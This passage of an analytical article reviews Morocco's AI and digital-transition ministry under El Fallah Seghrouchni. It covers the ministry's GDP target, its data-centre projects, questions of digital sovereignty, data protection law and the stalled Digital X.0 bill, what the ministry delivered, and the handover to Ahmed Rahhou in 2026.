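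In the same interview she proposed letting people send voice messages to public services, which AI would turn into text. Almost a quarter of Moroccans could not read in 2024, and in rural areas the share was 38%. The digital wallet she mentioned in Doha would hold people's official documents and work with the national identity card. It was still in development in February 2026.

### What 100 billion dirhams would mean

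According to Benzine, the ministry said in September 2026 that its economic goal was to generate 100 billion dirhams "of added value" for gross domestic product (GDP) by 2030. *Morocco targets $10 billion AI contribution to GDP by 2030* (El Jechtimi, 2026) put Morocco's GDP at about $170 billion, or 1,560 billion dirhams at roughly 9.2 dirhams to the dollar. The target therefore equals 6.4% of GDP in January 2026. If GDP grew by 5% a year in money terms, it would reach about 1,900 billion dirhams in 2030, and the target would equal 5.3% of it.

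This assumes that AI adds 100 billion dirhams in 2030 alone, which would mean a transformed economy. The wording could also mean a total over several years. Spread evenly over 2026 to 2030, that would be 20 billion a year, or 1.3% of GDP at its January 2026 level, which would amount to a useful new industry.

The government had already set the same target for the whole digital economy when it launched Digital Morocco 2030, according to Middle East Online's *Morocco unveils ‘Digital Morocco 2030’ strategy* (2024), although the target is not in the strategy's slides. TechAfrica News (2025) repeated it the following August. On the day of the AI launch, Njoya's *Moroccan Government Plans AI Roadmap to 2030, Targets $10B GDP Contribution* (2026) described the roadmap as complementing the digital strategy and its own $10 billion goal. If the two targets were separate, they would add up to 200 billion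 dirhams, nearly 13% of GDP.

More likely they largely overlap. El Fallah Seghrouchni said the AI gains would come mostly from data centres, cloud services, fibre networks and a skilled workforce. Digital Morocco 2030 already relied on nearly the same things, and a new fibre line adds to GDP whether or not it is used for AI.

The job targets make the overlap look odder. Digital Morocco 2030 expected 240,000 jobs and 100 billion dirhams of output, or about 420,000 dirhams per job. The AI plan expects the same output from 50,000 jobs, or 2 million dirhams per job. Data centres could explain part of the difference, since they are expensive and employ few people. The rest would have to come from AI making other workers more productive, which is possible but hard to measure, because the government would need to estimate what those workers would have produced without it.

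### Data centres and foreign partners

In the 2025 interview El Fallah Seghrouchni said she wanted at least three data centres: one in the north, one in Benguérir, north of Marrakesh, and one in Dakhla, in the Moroccan-controlled part of Western Sahara. By September 2026 the ministry had a list of projects that would raise national data-centre capacity to nearly 1 gigawatt. Capacity here means the electricity the centres can draw, and a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

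| Project | Planned size | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Dakhla campus, to run on renewable energy | About 500 megawatts | Feasibility studies began in April 2026 |
| Rabat data centre and sovereign cloud | 50 megawatts | On the ministry's list in September 2026 |
| AI Factory (data centre, centre of excellence and innovation hub) | 36 megawatts by the end of 2027 | Launch in April 2026 |
| Benguérir data centre | Extension of an existing site | On the ministry's list in September 2026 |
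| Tangier data centre | $16.6 billion | An investor's proposal in 2025 |

Dakhla accounts for about half of the planned capacity, and in April 2026 its planners were only starting to find out whether it was feasible. The AI Factory was the most concrete of the new projects. According to The North Africa Post's *Morocco’s AI and Data Center Ambitions Take Shape Amid Growing Digital Investment*, it is backed by 12 billion dirhams over two phases. That is more than the state's entire digital budget for 2024 to 2026. In 2025 El Fallah Seghrouchni was negotiating with the European Commission to bring an "AI factory" to Morocco, but it is unclear whether this project came out of those talks.

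She also signed agreements with foreign companies. In January 2026 she agreed a partnership with Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, to support generative AI tools in Morocco. On 16 July she signed a memorandum on AI with the Moroccan arm of Capgemini, a French IT services group, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le ministère de la Transition numérique s’allie à Capgemini pour l’IA* (2026). The US software company Oracle had already opened a research centre in Casablanca and employed 1,300 Moroccans.

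### How far the programmes serve digital sovereignty

Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to control the data, computing and software it depends on. El Fallah Seghrouchni considered it compatible with foreign involvement. She told ambassadors in Rabat that Morocco rejected "the choice between dependency and isolation", according to MCG24's *Digital Morocco 2030 Strategy*.

If officials used an AI assistant to summarise citizens' files, running it in the planned Rabat data centre under a Moroccan operator would keep the files in the country and under Moroccan law, an advantage over sending them abroad. But the chips would almost certainly be foreign, since Morocco does not make advanced AI chips. El Fallah Seghrouchni named the US chip company Nvidia as a possible participant in the Tangier project. If a foreign government restricted exports, the chips already in Rabat would keep working,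 but the ministry could not easily add more or replace those that failed.

Where the model runs matters just as much, and the contract's terms on this point matter more than the company's nationality. The ministry can keep the assistant working after the partnership ends if it has its own copy of a Mistral model. If the assistant instead sends each request to Mistral's servers, it will stop working when access ends, and citizens' files will leave the country with the requests.

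The Dakhla campus would have one part for the state's sovereign needs and another open to private investors, who could rent out computing to customers abroad. Private investment spreads the cost, but it also makes Morocco dependent on investors, who will build for whoever pays most. Morocco would need to reserve enough capacity for its public services in advance, or risk competing for it with foreign companies.

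The US International Trade Administration's *Morocco Country Commercial Guide* warns that requiring data to be stored in Morocco can limit the flow of data and raise costs, and it calls for more flexible cloud rules. This advice is not neutral, since American cloud companies would benefit from such changes, but the costs are real for a small Moroccan startup that could rent cheaper computing abroad. The two-part cloud policy that El Fallah Seghrouchni inherited is a reasonable compromise because it reserves the strictest rules for the state's data and vital infrastructure.

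Jazari Root may do more for sovereignty than the largest data centre. Global companies have less commercial reason to improve their models in Amazigh than in English or French, and a ministry that cannot test a model in its citizens' languages has to rely on the seller's claims about how well it works. Language data and testing skills also cost far less than a 500-megawatt campus, and Morocco would keep them if it changed supplier.

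## Laws, results and criticism, and what she left to her successor

Morocco had no AI law when El Fallah Seghrouchni took office and still had none when she left two years later. During her term, AI systems came under older, general laws, mainly the data protection law of 2009.

### The rules that applied

That law, number 09-08, covers personal data processed by any method. Organisations normally need consent or another legal ground, and must state their purpose and let people see and correct their data. With some exceptions, the law also bars decisions with legal effects that rest only on automated profiling. For example, a welfare office could not let software alone end a family's benefits because of the family's profile. But if an official approves every recommendation without opening the file, the office can argue that a person made the decision.

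The data protection commission, CNDP, enforces the law. Its president is Omar Seghrouchni, according to La lettre d'Artémis' *Perspectives stratégiques pour renforcer la protection et la conformité des données personnelles* (2025). Morocco cited this law and the CNDP, along with copyright rules for software and databases, in its submission to an AI consultation by the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO (2020).

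The CNDP also helped build systems of the kind it regulates. On 11 September 2025 it signed a memorandum with the ministry on a national platform for responsible AI, based on a large language model and adapted to Moroccan languages and law. El Fallah Seghrouchni gave her reasons in an article for TelQuel's *Comment le Maroc veut bâtir sa confiance numérique* (2025), a supplement produced with the ministry and the CNDP but without the involvement of TelQuel's newsroom. She wrote that nobody builds balconies without railings, and that developers should settle a system's safeguards just as early. She also wrote that citizens should be able to challenge the system's decisions and auditors should be able to check its rules and data.

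In February 2026 the ministry and the CNDP named the first partners for the planned digital wallet, including the land registry, the road safety agency and the social security fund, according to CNDP (2026). Involving the regulator early makes privacy more likely to shape the design. But if the wallet leaked data, the CNDP would have to investigate a project it had sponsored.

### Bills that did not become law

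Her main attempt to update the rules was Digital X.0, a framework bill on data governance, digital identity and the exchange of data between databases. Njoya (2025), in *Morocco Drafts Landmark Law to Govern AI, Data, and Digital Identity*, described a draft in which each sector has its own digital identity and can access only the data it needs. Any exchange between two bodies would require the user's explicit consent and be recorded. For example, a housing office could fetch a grant applicant's tax certificate if he agreed, and his consent would be logged, but the office could not see his medical file.

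Consent is a weak safeguard here, because an applicant who needs the grant can hardly refuse. El Fallah Seghrouchni herself argued in 2021 that consent must be freely given. Limiting what each office can see protects the applicant better, because it does not depend on his choice.

The bill would also set ethical and accountability principles for algorithms used in public administration and companies, according to CADE's *Morocco introduces Digital X.0 law to drive AI governance and digital sovereignty*. It is unclear who would enforce these principles. It is also unclear whether the bill would settle who pays for damage caused by an AI system, a gap UNESCO's assessors pointed out in 2024.

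Biometric Update's *Morocco prepares new legislation to accelerate digital transformation* reported that in November 2025 the Digital X.0 bill was with the General Secretariat of the Government, which reviews bills before they go to the Government Council, and had yet to go to parliament. Eight months later, El Fallah Seghrouchni told a cybersecurity event in Rabat that the bill was struggling because it bothered many people, and that she was fighting for it, according to Le360's *Souveraineté numérique*, a press review of the daily *Les Inspirations Eco*. The review names no opponents. Ministries that hold data would have reason to object, since they would have to share it on terms they did not set. There is no sign that the bill reached the Government Council before she left.

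Morocco World News reported that she also promised a law on digital services and a legal framework for putting the administration online. It is unclear whether these were separate from Digital X.0, and neither appears to have become law by October 2026.

### What the ministry delivered

On 3 November 2025, a year into her term, El Fallah Seghrouchni gave parliament a progress report, which TechAfrica News summarised in *Morocco Reviews Progress in Digital Transformation, Artificial Intelligence, and 5G Deployment* (2025). Much of it concerned work still under way. Later figures give some idea of the results, though most of them also come from the ministry.

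| Subject | Her account in November 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | Framework for digital administration in preparation | Digital X.0 still blocked in July 2026 |
| Public services | Shared national platforms on the way | 22% of procedures fully online in April 2026 |
| Jazari Institutes | Part of her work on responsible AI | Four formally set up by November 2026 |
| AI for children | Training programmes | 744 children in the main programme in April 2026 |
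| 5G | Projects worth more than 80 billion dirhams | Service began on 7 November 2025 |
| Amazigh | Progress in bringing it into the administration | Ministry's AI meeting assistant still lacked it in November 2026 |

In an April 2026 interview with the magazine Challenge, she said that Morocco had nearly 3,000 administrative procedures, of which 22% were fully online, 16% partly online and 62% not online at all. She added that about 1,140 digital services were being published on Idarati, the government's portal. These are almost certainly the same procedures that she counted as fully or partly online, since 38% of 3,000 is 1,140. She gave no comparable figure for 2024, so her figures don't show how many procedures went online while she was minister.

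Idarati X.0 was an app meant to bring services together around the digital wallet. In early 2026 the ministry expected to develop and test it within six months, according to Middle East AI News' *Morocco launches Idarati X.0 digital government platform*. By September the ministry had the Idarati AI assistant, but a version that would follow an application from request to result was still only planned in November.

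The training figures are less impressive than they look. In April 2026, 22,649 students were on digital courses, already more than the 2027 target of 22,500. But public universities had 21,125 the month before she took office. If the two figures count the same courses, enrolment rose by only 7% under her. JobInTech, the job-training programme she inherited, had more than 2,900 people in training, out of 15,000 planned over three years. AI Master Junior had 744 children, about 62 per region, although the ministry hoped to reach nearly 200,000 more through the football federation.

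Doctoral grants address the shortage of senior specialists more directly. In December 2025 El Fallah Seghrouchni told TelQuel that the ministry would fund 568 doctoral students by 2027, including 150 from the 2024–25 academic year. The following April, the figures were lower, at 550 in total and 99 for 2024–25. The ministry had selected another 251 students for 2025–26, bringing the total for the two years to 350.

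She also told TelQuel that outsourcing exports had reached 26.2 billion dirhams in 2024, above the Digital Morocco 2030 target of 25 billion for 2026. She was in office for only the last ten weeks of 2024. Her figures and the strategy's are probably measured differently, because the 29.9% growth she cited since 2022 implies exports of 20.2 billion that year, more than the strategy's own figure for 2023.

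The Jazari Institutes consisted mainly of plans and legal documents. Four had held general assemblies and completed their founding agreements, according to Hespress' *Morocco moves towards regulating artificial intelligence* (2026).

The ministry had about 1.73 billion dirhams for 2026 and had committed 109 million, or 6.31%, by mid-October, according to a parliamentary committee report covered in Hespress' *AI ministry bets on Moroccan models and a sovereign platform* (2026). The ministry blamed a transfer of 1.52 billion dirhams that the budget directorate had yet to approve. That accounts for most of the shortfall, since the ministry had committed about half of the remaining 210 million. Most of her last budget was therefore still awaiting approval when she left.

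International rankings don't help much in judging her term. Morocco's rankings of 100th for online public services and 88th for AI readiness both date from before she took office, and it is unclear whether the country reached its 2026 target of 85th for online services.

### Criticisms and her replies

Morocco recorded more than 12.6 million cyberattacks in 2024. When TelQuel asked how the country would protect its strategic infrastructure, El Fallah Seghrouchni listed prevention, detection, response and resilience, and gave the planned Dakhla data centres as a major example. But hackers can attack a server wherever it is. The cybersecurity innovation centre that her ministry set up with the state's information security directorate and the higher education ministry was a better answer, since defence depends on people who can find and fix weaknesses.

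She conceded much of the criticism about unequal access. At the Rabat event in July 2026 she said that gaps in connectivity and digital culture made reform harder. Eight months earlier she had told parliament of significant progress in rural and mountain areas, which is compatible with gaps remaining. Her remedy was training, and also services that people could reach by text message or USSD, the short codes that open menus on basic phones without an internet connection. These services would help someone with an old phone and poor coverage but not people who cannot read, for whom the voice messages she had proposed in 2025 were a better idea.

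Another criticism was that Morocco was not an original player in AI. Hespress' *Morocco joins the club of AI ministries* (2026) reported that this view was widespread, and recalled her reply in parliament that the country should aim to export AI solutions and not import them. In practice she relied on foreign partners. In the Challenge interview, she defended the partnership with Mistral on the grounds that open-weight models, which anyone can download, can run in Morocco, avoid dependence on one supplier and allow audits. That defence does not apply to cloud services such as Oracle's, where the supplier runs the infrastructure. Oracle was investing about 1.4 billion dirhams in two Moroccan cloud regions, and US courts can order American companies to hand over data they control abroad.

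Kassouwi observed in May 2025 that many of the AI initiatives were still projects. A year later El Fallah Seghrouchni said the tools were now active, but some of her own examples were at an early stage. The regional hub with UNDP was starting on its first uses. A public fund of 400 million dirhams, which would absorb the first losses to attract private investors, had received 47 applications and shortlisted nine management companies. The goal was to invest about 2.5 billion dirhams in startups. Her successor promised startups 2.5 billion dirhams in November, according to Alyaoum24's *Government reveals a 2.5-billion-dirham plan to develop AI in Morocco*. This is very probably the same money, which had not yet been raised.

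### A new government and a new ministry

PAM, the party that had proposed El Fallah Seghrouchni in 2024, came first in the election of 23 September 2026 with 97 seats. Its leader, Fatima Ezzahra El Mansouri, became the first woman to head a Moroccan government, a coalition of PAM, Istiqlal, USFP and PPS. The king appointed her 32-member cabinet on 16 October, according to Le360's *Une équipe élargie, politique, rajeunie et renouvelée*. El Fallah Seghrouchni was not in it, and it is unclear why.

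Ahmed Rahhou replaced her, with the rank of full minister, and took charge of artificial intelligence, digital transformation and administrative reform. Aïcha Guellaa became minister delegate under him for administrative reform, so two people shared the work El Fallah Seghrouchni had done alone.

At the handover on 19 October, she said the ministry's achievements included Digital Morocco 2030, the national AI conference, the AI roadmap and a national plan for administrative change, according to Hespress' *Rahhou takes over the AI ministry* (2026). She said the roadmap would take Morocco from consuming technology to producing it. Three of these achievements are plans and the other is a conference, and Digital Morocco 2030 predates her time as minister. It is unclear what post, if any, she has taken up since.

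Rahhou is an engineer who started in the computing department of the airline Royal Air Maroc, ran the bank CIH and chaired Morocco's competition council. Critics complained that he was 68 and not an AI specialist. Le360's *Ahmed Rahhou au ministère de l’IA* answered that a minister has to manage experts, not be a researcher. El Fallah Seghrouchni's term offers some support for this, because she knew the science far better than most ministers and her main obstacles were a stalled bill and an unapproved budget transfer.

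He kept most of her programme. The AI roadmap he presented to a parliamentary committee on 10 November had the same three headings and ten programmes. He also kept the Jazari Institutes and the work with Mistral and Oracle. For 2027 the ministry planned Morocco's first open-source national language model, using about 300 million units of text and 10,000 hours of recorded Moroccan Arabic. If the units are tokens, the word fragments that models process, this is far too little to train a large model from scratch, which takes trillions of tokens. It could be enough to adapt an existing model, which the ministry had begun trying to do.

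He also planned a voice version of the Idarati assistant and a dashboard for the ministry's AI platform that would track active users, completed tasks, time saved and the cost of each operation. With figures like these, the ministry could tell whether people benefit from the services, which it cannot tell from counts of procedures and enrolments.

Rahhou was more specific about legislation than the published accounts of Digital X.0. He told Hespress (*Morocco plans to regulate AI without obligations on global companies*, 2026) that a future law, still under discussion, would divide uses of AI into banned, regulated and free. Using someone's voice or image would require their consent, and some uses would need prior authorisation. Companies such as OpenAI would have no specific obligations because they only provide the service.

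Rahhou said the European Union had taken the same approach, but its AI Act puts duties on the companies that develop general-purpose models. A Moroccan woman who found a fake video of herself online could bring a case against the person who made it, if she could find them, but her country's new law would give her no claim against the company whose tool produced it.

Within weeks the new division of labour was reportedly causing trouble. Le360's *Rahhou vs Guellaa*, a press review of the daily *Assabah*, reported that Rahhou wanted to confine Guellaa to digitising the administration, while her supporters said her mandate also covered simplifying procedures and modernising public services. Some officials complained that Rahhou treated her as a senior civil servant under his orders. The story relies on unnamed sources and includes no reply from either minister. The boundary is hard to draw in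 any case, because putting a procedure online usually means first deciding which of its steps to drop.
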